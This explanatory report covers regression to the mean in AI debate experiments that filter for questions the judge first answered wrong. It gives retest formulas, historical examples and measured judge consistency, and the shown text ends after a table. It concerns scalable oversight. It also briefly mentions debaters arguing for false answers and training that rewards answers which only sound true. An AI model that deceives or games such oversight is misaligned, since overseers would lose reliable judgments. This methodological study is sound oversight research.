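# Regression to the mean in debate experiments that keep only questions the judge first got wrong

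## What does a debate experiment measure, and why keep only questions the judge got wrong?

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot answer alone. Two debaters, usually copies of the same AI model, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less or reasons less well than they do picks one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. In that version, two agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie, at least when an equally capable opponent is looking for the flaw.

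Researchers can't settle by argument alone whether that holds for real judges, so they run experiments, and the main result is usually how often the judge picks the right answer. Some designs run debates only on questions the judge first got wrong. There are good reasons for this, but scores on such questions tend to rise when the judge is asked again, with or without a debate. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of cases picked for an extreme result to come out less extreme the next time.

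### Two debaters, a judge and an answer key

Debate is meant for questions whose answers the supervisor can't check, but a debate experiment needs an answer key to show whether the debate helped. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the usual solution, called sandwiching. Researchers who know the right answers give the debate to a non-expert judge who doesn't, and see whether the judge reaches the level of an existing expert.

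In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran a debate experiment using science-fiction short stories. The judge saw a reading-comprehension question and two possible answers, one of them correct, but not the story. Two debaters who had read the story each defended a different answer and could quote short passages, which the judge knew were verbatim. Before the debate, the judge recorded how likely each answer seemed. After each round, the judge could stop or accept a small penalty to hear more.

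Language models can fill all three roles. In the main set-up of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models debated for three rounds, writing at the same time, with at most 150 words per argument. A judge then read the transcript and chose an answer. Model judges read each debate twice, with the order of the debaters swapped, because they tend to favour an answer based on where it appears.

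The experiment repeats this over a few hundred questions, and the judge's accuracy is the share the judge answers correctly. "Judge" here always means the person or model that gives the final answer. A judge who guesses between two answers will score about 50%.

### What the score is compared with

Suppose a judge scores 80% after debate. Whether debate helped depends on what the same judge would have scored without it. The no-debate baseline measures this as the judge's accuracy when shown only the question and the candidate answers. Khan and colleagues call this the naive judge. The baseline also helps reveal prior knowledge, since an AI judge may have seen the questions, or the texts behind them, during training.

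Most studies measure the baseline as a separate condition. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measure it in the same sitting. Each judge picks an answer and states a confidence, reads the debate, then answers the same question again. This has the advantage of showing changes in both directions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) uses a similar before-and-after record to count how many judges moved from a wrong answer to a right one, and how many moved from right to wrong.

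The other common comparison is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. One adviser, the consultant, argues for one of the two answers while the judge asks questions. In the standard version, the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, and the judge has no way of knowing when. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used method that trains a model on people's ratings of its output. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training rewards any answer that sounds true.

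Consultancy is a fairly weak baseline, though. A judge who believes the consultant nine times out of ten, whichever side the consultant is on, scores 90% when the consultant is right and 10% when the consultant is wrong. That averages to 50%, no better than chance, and the judge might well do better answering alone. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge in Khan and colleagues' experiments was about that trusting. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason, and they regard a clear win over the judge's own unaided answers as much stronger evidence for debate. A study can easily support the claim that debate beats consultancy without supporting the claim that debate beats no debate.

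### Two ways to put the judge at a disadvantage

The judge has to lack something, or the debaters have nothing to supply. Researchers arrange this in one of two ways.

Experimenters can hide information from the judge. In the story experiments, the debaters have the text and the judge does not, so the judge may be as capable as they are and still be unable to answer. This gives the experimenter a low baseline with little effort. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge began between 45% and 55% confident in either answer, and in Khan and colleagues' experiments, model judges without the story scored 48% and human judges 60%. It also gives a natural ceiling, which is the accuracy of a judge who reads the whole text. Kenton and colleagues object that the handicap is artificial. The gap between people and very capable AI systems will presumably involve reasoning and knowledge as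 well as access to a document, and a debater who reads out the decisive passage shows only that debate can retrieve evidence, not that it can improve judgment.

The alternative to hiding information from the judge is to use a weaker model as the judge. The judge sees the whole problem and a proposed solution, and has to check the solution against the problem with the debaters' help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired Gemini 3.1 Pro as debater with Gemini 3 Flash as judge on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Working alone, Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles and Flash solved 12.5%.

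A weaker judge is the more realistic handicap, but it gives the experimenter much less control over the judge's baseline accuracy. Carro and colleagues wrote questions about scientific and technological developments that few members of the public would know about, such as mirror life, and used Claude Opus 4.5 for the debaters. The commercial models they used as judges still scored roughly 85% to 93% before reading any of the debate.

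### Why look only at the failures?

With a baseline of 90%, debate can add at most ten points, and in practice it adds less. Suppose the judge gets 900 of 1,000 questions right unaided. Debate corrects half of the 100 mistakes, which is an impressive rate, but the wrong side also persuades the judge to abandon 5% of the 900 right answers. The judge gains 50 right answers and loses 45, so accuracy rises only from 90% to 90.5%, and a reader of the results table would conclude that debate did nothing.

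Researchers often find that their questions are too easy to show a difference between debate formats. Elasky and Nakasako report that in an earlier set of coding and puzzle experiments, one model family scored so close to the ceiling on the coding questions that no format could do much better than another. A follow-up paper, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), lists four datasets that the researchers dropped because their models had nearly solved them. A harder dataset would help, but hard datasets with reliable answer keys are scarce, and the same list includes several others dropped for bad labels. It is easier to remove the easy questions from a dataset one already has. Each debate also takes several long model outputs or an hour of somebody's attention, which seems wasteful for questions the judge can already answer.

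There is also a more principled reason to keep only the questions the judge got wrong, which is that an overseer who is already right gains little from a debate. People want debate to help with questions they would otherwise get wrong, and Michael and colleagues describe their aim as letting a judge determine the answers to questions the judge could not answer alone. On this view, an average over all questions includes many where the judge needed no help, so accuracy on the questions the judge first got wrong is closer to a measure of how useful debate is.

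This argument is weaker than it looks, because a real overseer has no answer key and so cannot pick out the questions they would get wrong. They would have to use debate on all the questions, and the 45 lost answers in the example above would be real losses. Elasky and Nakasako make a similar-sounding point, that oversight matters most where the AI systems being supervised are wrong. But that concerns the debaters' errors, while filtering on failure selects for the judge's errors, and a question can easily have one without the other.

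The third motive is a hunch that debate might do better where the judge's unaided accuracy is low. In an appendix, Khan and colleagues describe trying debate with no information hidden and GPT-4 as both debaters and the judge. On nine of ten standard benchmarks, it did worse than simpler ways of asking a single model. Because GPT-4's unaided accuracy had been above 70% on every dataset they had tried, they tested the hunch on GPQA, a set of questions by experts in biology, physics and chemistry, on which GPT-4 scored under 40%. They report, only as an anecdote, that the debaters did not know enough to build a persuasive case, so the judge got no help from them.

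That is roughly what one should expect when all three are the same model, since a question too hard for the judge will tend to be too hard for the debaters. The guess has had more support where the debaters stay strong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge, then handicapped the judge further by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. An extra round of rebuttal helped the handicapped judge but made no difference to the ordinary one, and they suggest that the handicapped judge had more room to improve.

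Both pieces of evidence concern judges that do badly on a whole body of questions. Filtering on failure goes further by keeping only the individual questions a judge missed when asked. Much of the rest of this report examines whether missing a question means the judge is bad at questions of that kind.

### The filter

The basic procedure is short:

1. Ask the judge every question once, without debate. These answers are the filtering run.
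2. Discard every question the judge answered correctly.
3. Run a debate on each question that remains, and have the judge answer it again.
4. Report the share of those questions that the judge now gets right.

Some versions use another model's failures in the first two steps in place of the judge's own.

Suppose a judge answers 1,000 questions, each with two candidate answers, and gets 700 right in the filtering run. The experimenter drops those 700 and runs debates on the other 300. After the debates, the judge picks the correct answer on 120 of them, or 40%. The apparent gain is the accuracy after debate minus the accuracy in the filtering run, which here is 40 points, from 0% to 40%. These figures are invented but plausible. The gain looks like far more convincing evidence that debate helps than the half-point gain in the earlier example, and it comes on the questions where the judge needed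 help.

Because the experimenter keeps a question only if the judge first got it wrong, a judge who gets 95% of a dataset right and a judge who gets 55% right both start at exactly 0% on the kept questions. Even the most misleading debate can't lower that score, because the filter discarded the other 700 questions, including every right answer that the debaters might have talked the judge out of. If each question has two candidate answers, a judge who changes an answer on one of the 300 kept questions can only change it to the correct one, so a switch prompted by a terrible argument, or made for no reason at all, raises the score as much as a switch prompted by a good argument.

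## Why does accuracy rise when the same questions are asked again without debate?

A judge can miss a question because they don't know enough to answer it, or because they were unsure and guessed wrong. The filter keeps both kinds of question, since both got a wrong answer in the first run. If the experimenter asks the kept questions again, a judge who was guessing between two answers will be right about half the time. Accuracy on the kept questions therefore rises from 0% with no debate, no new information and no change in the judge. How far it rises depends on how many of the first wrong answers were unlucky guesses.

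### Galton's peas and parents

Regression to the mean was known long before debate experiments. In 1886, Francis Galton's *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* described it in sweet peas and then in people. Galton had sorted pea seeds into seven sizes, sent sets to friends around Britain to plant, and measured the seeds of the next generation. The largest parent seeds were 21 hundredths of an inch across, and their offspring averaged 17.5 hundredths. The smallest were 15 hundredths, and their offspring averaged 15.3. The difference between the largest and smallest groups therefore shrank from 6 hundredths of an inch in the parents to about 2 in the offspring.

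To get human evidence, Galton offered prizes for family records and collected the heights of 928 adult children of 205 couples. He multiplied the women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with the men's, then averaged each couple's heights into a single "mid-parent" height. Tall parents had tall children, but the children were typically only about two-thirds as far above the average, so a couple three inches above it would have children about two inches above it. The children of short parents were likewise closer to the average than their parents were. Bland and Altman (1994), in *Regression towards the mean*, trace the statistical term "regression" to Galton's paper, from a Latin root meaning "going back".

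Galton thought the cause was biological. He believed that children inherit partly from their parents and partly from remoter ancestors, whose average height is close to that of the population. But when he used the same table to look up parents from their children's heights, he found that the average height of a tall man's parents was only one-third as far from the population average as the man's own height. (This fraction differs from the one for children because the average of two people's heights varies less than one person's height.) Ancestry can't explain this result, because parents don't inherit height from their children.

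Galton explained without biology why very tall men tend to have parents closer to average height. People of roughly average height are so numerous that a very tall man is more often the unusually tall son of fairly ordinary parents than the typical son of very tall ones. The same reasoning applies to a list of questions a judge got wrong. The list includes some questions the judge nearly always gets wrong and others it often gets right but happened to miss. There may be many of the second kind simply because the dataset contains many of them.

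### Picking cases by a noisy measurement

Suppose a clinic measures everyone's blood pressure once, enrols the people with the highest readings in a trial, and gives them a pill. Some of them usually have high blood pressure, while others just had an unusually high reading that day. At the next visit the average reading will be lower even if the pill has no effect. Morton and Torgerson (2005), in *Regression to the mean*, warn that researchers can mistake this drop for an effect of treatment. They also stress that the group's average moves towards that of the population, but any one patient's reading may rise, fall or stay the same.

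In *Regression to the mean*, Barnett, van der Pols and Dobson (2005) describe the effect as natural variation in repeated data that looks like real change. They find that it becomes more noticeable as measurement error grows, and when researchers follow up only a sub-sample chosen by its first measurement. Keeping only the questions a judge first got wrong meets both conditions. Those questions all had the worst possible score, and a single right-or-wrong answer is about the coarsest possible measurement of a judge's ability.

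Medical statisticians can correct for regression to the mean when a trial has no control group. *Regression to the Mean-Adjusted Sample-Size Determination for Cutoff-Selected Single-Arm Pre-Post Studies* (2026), for example, splits the total change into the part expected from regression alone and a remainder attributed to the treatment. That method assumes measurements that roughly follow a bell curve, as blood pressure might. A judge's answer is either right or wrong, and Wilson (2016), in *A method for quantifying the regression to the mean effect*, found very little written about data that isn't continuous. But the calculation is easier for a single right-or-wrong answer than for blood pressure.

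### The retest formula

Each question has a success probability p, the chance that this judge answers it correctly if asked afresh without debate. A question the judge knows might have a p of 0.95, and a pure guess between two answers has a p of 0.5. The average of p over the whole pool, μ, is the judge's expected no-debate baseline. The variance of p, σ², measures how much p differs from one question to the next.

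The derivation assumes that a question's p stays the same from one run to the next and that runs are independent given p, meaning that once p is known, the outcome of the first run doesn't help predict the outcome of the second.

The judge fails a question with probability 1−p, and fails it and then gets it right on the retest with probability (1−p)p. Averaging both over the pool, and writing E[ ] for that average, gives the expected accuracy on the kept questions when the judge answers them again:

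retest accuracy = E[p(1−p)] / E[1−p]

The bottom of the fraction is 1−μ. The top is μ − E[p²], and since the variance is by definition E[p²] − μ², the top equals μ(1−μ) − σ². Dividing through:

retest accuracy = μ − σ²/(1−μ)

So the judge does worse on the kept questions than on the whole pool, by σ²/(1−μ), but usually a good deal better than 0%.

The formula is easier to use with a correlation in place of the variance. Score each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and compare two no-debate runs across all the questions. The scores in each run have variance μ(1−μ), and their covariance between runs is σ². The retest correlation is therefore ρ = σ²/(μ(1−μ)), and substituting it gives:

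retest accuracy = μ(1−ρ)

If ρ is 1, every question has a p of either 0 or 1, so the judge gets the same questions wrong every time and accuracy on the kept questions stays at 0%. If ρ is 0, p is the same for every question, so the failed questions were no harder than the rest and accuracy returns to μ. Wilson illustrates this second case with coins. If you toss 1,000 fair coins, keep only the ones that land heads, and toss those again, the share of heads drops from 100% to about 50%, even though the coins haven't changed. Real judges presumably fall between these extremes. Under the independence assumption, ρ can't be negative because a variance can't be negative, so expected retest accuracy never exceeds the judge's baseline over the whole pool.

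Independence is a strong assumption for some judges. A person who sees the same question twice in an afternoon will probably remember their answer and repeat it, and a model may do the same if its earlier answer is still in its context. The last formula holds without this assumption. If two runs have the same average accuracy μ and their scores have a correlation of ρ, then among the questions the judge got wrong in the first run, the share right in the second is μ(1−ρ), whatever produced the correlation. Independence matters for connecting ρ to the spread of p and for predicting what happens after several failures.

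We can't observe p directly, so it helps that the formula uses ρ, which we can measure by running the baseline twice. The two runs do have to resemble the situation of interest. If the judge repeated old answers from memory, the measured correlation would be too high, and the formula would underestimate the rise for a judge who answers the questions afresh.

### An example with 1,000 questions

In an invented example, a judge answers 1,000 questions, each with two candidate answers. The judge knows the answer to 400 of them but occasionally makes a mistake, and guesses on another 400. On the last 200, the wrong answer looks right, so the judge does much worse than chance.

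| Questions | Number | p | Expected failures | Expected right on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 400 | 0.95 | 20 | 19 |
| Guessed | 400 | 0.5 | 200 | 100 |
| Misleading | 200 | 0.1 | 180 | 18 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.6 (average) | 400 | 137 |

Baseline accuracy is 60%, so the filter keeps 400 of the 1,000 questions. When the judge answers those 400 again without debate, it should get 137 right, or 34.25%. The judge got all 400 wrong in the filtering run, so an experimenter comparing the two runs would record an apparent gain of 34 points.

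Most of it comes from the guesses. They make up half of the kept questions and supply 100 of the 137 new right answers.

The formula gives the same result as the count. The average of p² over the pool is 0.463, so σ² is 0.463 − 0.36 = 0.103. Dividing σ² by μ(1−μ) = 0.24 gives ρ ≈ 0.43, and 0.6 × (1 − 0.43) is about 0.34.

The same correlation would explain the entire hypothetical 40-point gain at the end of the previous section. With a ρ of 0.43 and a baseline of 70%, that judge would score 0.7 × 0.57, or 40%, on the failed questions without any debate. The debates may have helped or done nothing, and an experimenter can't tell which from the filtered score alone.

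At any fixed ρ, the rise is also larger for better judges. With a ρ of 0.43, accuracy on the failed questions would go from 0% to about 31% for a judge with a 55% baseline, and to about 51% for a judge with a 90% baseline. The stronger judge gains more because it is more likely to be right when asked again, but a reader who saw only the filtered scores might conclude that strong judges benefit more from debate. In practice ρ will also differ between judges, so the better of two judges need not show the larger rise.

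### How high is the correlation in real models?

A ρ of 0.43 may be too low for many language models. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, gave four small models the same 2,000 ten-option multiple-choice questions on physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered every question ten times, with the usual randomness in its answers switched on. The correlation between single answers ranged from 0.735 for Llama 3.1 to 0.958 for Qwen 3.

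Putting those figures into the formula gives much smaller rises than in the example. Llama 3.1 averaged 38.6%, so it should score about 10% on a retest of the questions it missed the first time. Qwen 3 averaged 47.7% and should score about 2%. The rises are small because the models were mostly consistent in which questions they got right or wrong. An earlier version, Llama 3, got 906 of the 2,000 questions wrong all ten times and 524 right all ten times, so chance could visibly affect its results on fewer than a third of them.

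These questions have ten options, whereas most debate experiments use two-choice questions. A blind guess is right 10% of the time with ten options and 50% of the time with two, so a judge that first got a two-choice question wrong is much more likely to get it right by luck when asked again. A high correlation in one setting is therefore weak evidence of a high correlation in another, and an experimenter would do better to measure it on their own judge and questions.

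### Requiring several failures in a row

An experimenter might hope to remove the bad luck by keeping only questions that the judge fails repeatedly. This helps, but in the 1,000-question example it takes a lot of repeats. With k failures in a row, the formula becomes:

retest accuracy = E[p(1−p)ᵏ] / E[(1−p)ᵏ]

If only questions the judge got wrong twice are kept, 263 remain, and the judge would still get 25.5% of them right on the next attempt. Requiring three failures leaves 196 questions and a retest accuracy of 20.2%. Each extra run removes about half of the remaining questions the judge guesses on but only a tenth of the misleading ones, so the misleading questions make up a growing share. Retest accuracy therefore falls toward 10% but never below it, because the judge has a 10% chance of getting a misleading question right on any attempt, however many times it has already failed.

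The limit of 10% comes from the simple make-up of the example, in which no question has a p below 0.1. Real questions are more likely to vary smoothly, and a common way to model this is with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, a and b, and its average is a/(a+b). One can think of them roughly as the number of successes and failures already on record. Each new failure adds one to b, so after k failures in a row:

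retest accuracy = a/(a+b+k)

Under this model, the correlation ρ is 1/(a+b+1). Setting a to about 0.80 and b to about 0.53 reproduces the example's baseline of 60% and its correlation of 0.43. The two versions must then agree after one failure, but they diverge after that.

| Failures in a row | Questions left in the example | Retest accuracy in the example | Retest accuracy with the matching Beta |
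|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 34.25% | 34.25% |
| 2 | 263 | 25.5% | 24.0% |
| 3 | 196 | 20.2% | 18.4% |
| 10 | 70 | 10.2% | 7.0% |

With the Beta version, retest accuracy keeps falling towards zero as the filter requires more failures, because the curve includes questions with p arbitrarily close to 0. So μ and ρ are enough to predict retest accuracy after a filter based on one failure, but for a stricter filter the experimenter also has to know or assume something about how p varies across the pool. The gap between the versions is small after two or three failures, at least in this example.

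Some filters count right answers over several attempts, for instance by keeping only questions with at most one right answer in five. *Regression to the mean for the bivariate binomial distribution* (2019) also works out the effect for such counts, and *Quantifying and Estimating Regression to the Mean Effect for Bivariate Beta-Binomial Distribution* (2024) does so for Beta-distributed success probabilities.

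*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) shows that models can still get some questions right after a strict filter. The benchmark contains 2,500 very hard academic questions. Contributors had to test each question on several leading models before submitting it, and they could submit an exact-answer question only if every model got it wrong. When the organisers later ran the same models on the finished benchmark, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attribute these scores to noise in the models' answers, and caution that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

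The published scores don't come from a clean retest of questions that every model had got wrong. Multiple-choice questions, about a quarter of the benchmark, could go forward even if one model had answered correctly, to allow for lucky guesses. If one model had been right on every multiple-choice question, that could have added about six points to the four models' average score, which is more than their actual average. Reviewers also revised questions after the models had tried them. Some of the rise above zero is probably regression to the mean, but the published scores don't show how much.

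### Keeping the right answers instead

Regression to the mean also works in the other direction. Suppose the experimenter in the 1,000-question example keeps only the 600 questions the judge got right. On a retest, the judge should get 463 of the 600 right, or 77.2%. Accuracy on these questions started at 100%, so this looks like a loss of almost 23 points. In general, retest accuracy after one right answer is μ + ρ(1−μ).

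On the 600 questions it first got right, the judge loses 137 right answers when asked again, the same number it gains on the 400 it first got wrong. If the judge has probability p of answering a question right, then a wrong answer followed by a right one has probability (1−p)p, the same as a right answer followed by a wrong one. In a retest of all 1,000 questions, the gains and losses therefore cancel on average, and accuracy stays at 60%. An experimenter who retests only the 400 failures counts the 137 gains but misses the 137 losses, which occur on the questions left out.

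Kelly and Price (2005) describe how Horace Secrist mistook regression to the mean for real convergence in his 1933 book, *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business*. Secrist had followed companies over time and concluded that they were all converging towards mediocrity. The statistician Harold Hotelling pointed out the error the same year. Companies picked for unusually high or low profits tend to have more ordinary profits later, even if profits across all companies remain just as spread out. Likewise, each of the judge's 1,000 questions keeps the same success probability p when it is asked again, rather than drifting towards 60%.

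Selecting questions that a model first got right can be sensible when the researcher wants to measure instability. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) tracks questions through eight presentations and reports "retention", the share of initially correct questions that a model still gets right every time. A judge like the one in the example would have 77% retention at the second presentation and about 44% by the eighth, while its accuracy stayed at 60%. The falling retention could be mistaken for a decline in ability, but the study guards against this by also reporting accuracy in each presentation.

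Cacioli found that scores moved in both directions between Llama 3 and its successor, Llama 3.1. He set aside the questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong. Of the remaining questions, Llama 3 had answered 454 correctly at most 20% of the time, and Llama 3.1 did reliably better on 163 of these and worse on none. Llama 3 had answered another 187 correctly at least 80% of the time, and Llama 3.1 did worse on 105 of these and better on none. Each score was an average over ten answers, so luck played a smaller part than it would in a filter based on one answer, and Cacioli argues that some of the movement reflects real differences between the versions. Accuracy over the full set of 2,000 questions rose by only 1.6 points, so looking only at the questions Llama 3 did badly on would have made the improvement seem far larger.

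## How much do judges' answers vary from one asking to the next?

Most debate studies report the judge's baseline accuracy, μ, but predicting how much accuracy will rise on failed questions also requires the retest correlation, ρ. Researchers who study language models as judges have measured something close to ρ, but none of them measured it for a judge in a debate experiment. Their judges usually pick the better of two written responses, so the figures are only a rough guide.

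How much a judge's answers vary also depends on what changes between the two runs. A judge may be very consistent when it reads the same prompt twice, but much less consistent when someone swaps the order of the options.

### Random sampling

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's probabilities as they are, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token.

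In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict on that pair. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on 8 of the pairs, but on another 8, more than 20% of its verdicts differed from its most common one. Yagubyan chose responses of similar quality, which makes disagreement more likely, and shuffled their order between trials, so some of the variation comes from order rather than sampling.

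Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found less agreement on MT-Bench, a set of responses to open-ended questions. Qwen 3, the most consistent judge they tested there, gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. These figures show how often verdicts change, but ρ concerns right and wrong answers, and a preference between two decent essays is neither right nor wrong.

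Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, comes closer. Wang splits the variation in a model's scores into a part due to some questions being harder than others and a part due to the model answering the same question differently each time. The first part's share of the total is ρ. Across many benchmarks, Wang finds that success probabilities roughly follow a Beta distribution with parameters μ and 1−μ, where μ is the model's baseline accuracy. For a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, ρ is 1/(a+b+1). Here the parameters add up to 1, so ρ is about 1/2. If asked the questions it had failed again, a model would then get about half its baseline accuracy on them.

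The figure of one half is very rough. Wang fitted the curves to pooled answers from models of similar accuracy, and the fits for stronger models imply a higher ρ. Cacioli's four small models also had higher correlations. Temperature also affects how much answers vary. When Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, random variation in the answers outweighed differences between questions at temperature 0.8, and the reverse was true at 0.2.

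### What is left at temperature zero

An experimenter can set the temperature to zero. If the judge then gives the same answer every time, ρ is 1 and accuracy on the failed questions doesn't rise by itself, so any gain after debate would have to come from the debate.

Even at temperature zero, judges don't always give the same answer. Computers round numbers, so the same sum can come out slightly differently when the hardware adds the terms in a different order. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, which differed in the type and number of processors and in how many questions they handled at once. In one example, the most likely next word on one set-up was "know", at 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". On another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one word differs, the rest of the answer can be completely different.

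The effect on accuracy varied a lot. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that reasons at length before answering, the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups was about 9 points on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and about 1 point on a set of 500 mathematics problems. Doing the arithmetic at higher precision removed nearly all of the variation, but researchers who use a commercial model over the internet usually can't choose the hardware or which other requests the provider processes alongside theirs. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by the company Thinking Machines Lab that identifies those other requests as a main reason such services give varying answers.

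Judges tested at temperature zero usually repeated their answers, but not always. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same score on all three runs for 94% of items. Yagubyan's two judges differed from their usual verdicts 2.8% and 7.9% of the time.

The largest study, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), had 17 judges repeat their verdicts three to five times at temperature zero. One of its benchmarks, JudgeBench, has 350 pairs of responses labelled for objective correctness, so it is possible to estimate ρ.

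Suppose a judge changes its verdict on a share d of the questions between two runs, and is equally accurate in both. With only two possible verdicts, each change either corrects an error or creates one, and since accuracy stays the same, half the changes must go each way. So d/2 of all questions go from wrong to right, out of the 1−μ that the judge first got wrong:

retest accuracy = d / (2(1−μ))

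Setting this equal to μ(1−ρ) gives:

ρ = 1 − d / (2μ(1−μ))

GLM-5, for example, had an accuracy of 80.4%, and two of its runs agreed on 84% of verdicts, so the disagreement rate d is 0.16. ρ is then 1 − 0.16/(2 × 0.804 × 0.196), or about 0.49. Retest accuracy is 0.16/(2 × 0.196), or about 41%.

| Judge | Accuracy (μ) | Verdicts that differ between two runs (d) | Estimated ρ | Estimated retest accuracy on failed questions |
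|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 64.5% | 2.1% | 0.95 | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 6.7% | 0.78 | 18% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 86.4% | 9.9% | 0.58 | 36% |
| GLM-5 | 80.4% | 16.0% | 0.49 | 41% |

The invented judge with a ρ of 0.43 was therefore plausible, even at temperature zero. Kimi K2.5 changed only about one verdict in ten, but it made so few errors that those changes would correct over a third of its errors.

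The table's inputs are somewhat uncertain. Norman and colleagues label their agreement figures as Krippendorff's α, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, but the table treats them as plain agreement rates because only that reading fits the other figures they publish. For GLM-5, 8.1% of single verdicts differed from the majority of its three runs. When three runs split two to one, one of the three verdicts is in the minority but two of the three pairs disagree, so GLM-5's pairs disagreed about 16% of the time. If the figures are α after all, and the two verdicts were about equally common, every retest accuracy in the table should be halved. The estimates also assume that the judges never declared a tie. All four judges ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and they might be more or less consistent with it on.

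### Answer order, wording and extraction

Qwen 3 8B looks almost perfectly consistent in the table, where each run repeated the same prompt. But when Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the two responses, it changed its verdict on 36.7% of pairs. If an experimenter filtered with the responses in one order and retested in the other, the same formula would give a ρ of about 0.20 and a retest accuracy of about 52%, compared with 3% when the order was fixed. This assumes similar accuracy in both orders.

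The average judge changed 17.3% of its JudgeBench verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped. Qwen 3 8B was among the least consistent judges, while Claude Opus 4.6 changed only 2.2% of its verdicts. An experimenter can keep the order fixed or, as Khan and colleagues did, have the judge read each debate in both orders.

The prompt's wording is harder to hold fixed. Yagubyan wrote two prompts that asked for the same judgment in different words and tried both on ten of the pairs, 20 times per judge. The most common verdict differed between the two prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and pair. The sample is small, and some of those verdicts may have been close enough to change even with the same prompt.

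The program that extracts the final answer from the judge's reply may also mark a correct answer wrong because it came in an unexpected format. Wang counts both prompt format and answer extraction as sources of noise. If the no-debate prompt produces more replies that the program can't read than the debate prompt does, the filter will collect questions the judge answered correctly but in the wrong format, and these will be marked correct after the debate.

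Studies of repeatability usually isolate the randomness in a model's output by deliberately holding other conditions fixed. For instance, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 20 answers per question from each model in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, using the same prompt, settings and scoring rules each time. A debate experiment also changes other conditions between the filtering run and the final answer.

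### Why a fully deterministic judge is not exempt

If the experimenter controls the hardware and gets the same answer on every identical run, the judge is deterministic only for that exact prompt. The debate changes the prompt. In Khan and colleagues' main set-up, a transcript could add 900 words to it.

On a two-choice question, a judge might give the wrong answer a probability of 50.1% and the right one 49.9%. At temperature zero it will get this question wrong every time, and repeated baseline runs won't show how close the probabilities were. But almost any added text will change them a little. If the shift is equally likely to go either way, the judge will switch to the right answer about half the time, for reasons unrelated to the arguments. Questions the judge narrowly got right will turn into errors just as often, but the filter has already excluded them.

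When a debate changes the judge's answer to a question, that is a real effect of the debate on that question, but 900 words about something else might have changed the answer too.

For a deterministic judge, p must be the chance of a right answer across prompts that differ in ways that shouldn't matter. Repeating the exact baseline prompt will give a ρ that is too high and a predicted rise that is too small. Varying the order and wording between baseline runs gives a better estimate, as would showing the judge a placebo transcript, which is shaped like a debate but contains no useful argument. How much this matters depends on how many of the judge's errors are near-ties. A judge that is confident in all its wrong answers would show hardly any rise.

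### Human judges

People's answers vary too, but the amount is much harder to measure because, as Wang points out, people can't completely forget what they thought before.

Guessing is probably the largest source of variation. In Michael and colleagues' story experiments, judges began most debates with little idea which answer was right. If the researchers had made judges choose at that point and kept only the questions they got wrong, that would have left about half the questions, selected more or less at random.

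People also misread questions or click the wrong button. Such lapses are rarer than bad guesses, but a person who lapses on a question they know will nearly always get it right the next time. A person asked the same question twice may remember their first answer. An experimenter could avoid this by putting the failed questions to a second person, but two people also know different things, so their answers would make each person's answers look less repeatable than they are.

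### Stable totals can hide unstable answers

Researchers sometimes conclude that a judge is consistent because its accuracy is nearly the same across several runs. In *VeRA*, a paper on generating new mathematics problems, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared how a single GPT-5.2 judge and a debate among five copies of the same model accepted or rejected 195 candidate answers to 58 competition problems. They ran the single judge three times.

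| Run | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.8% | 25 | 28 |
| 2 | 72.8% | 23 | 30 |
| 3 | 73.8% | 26 | 25 |

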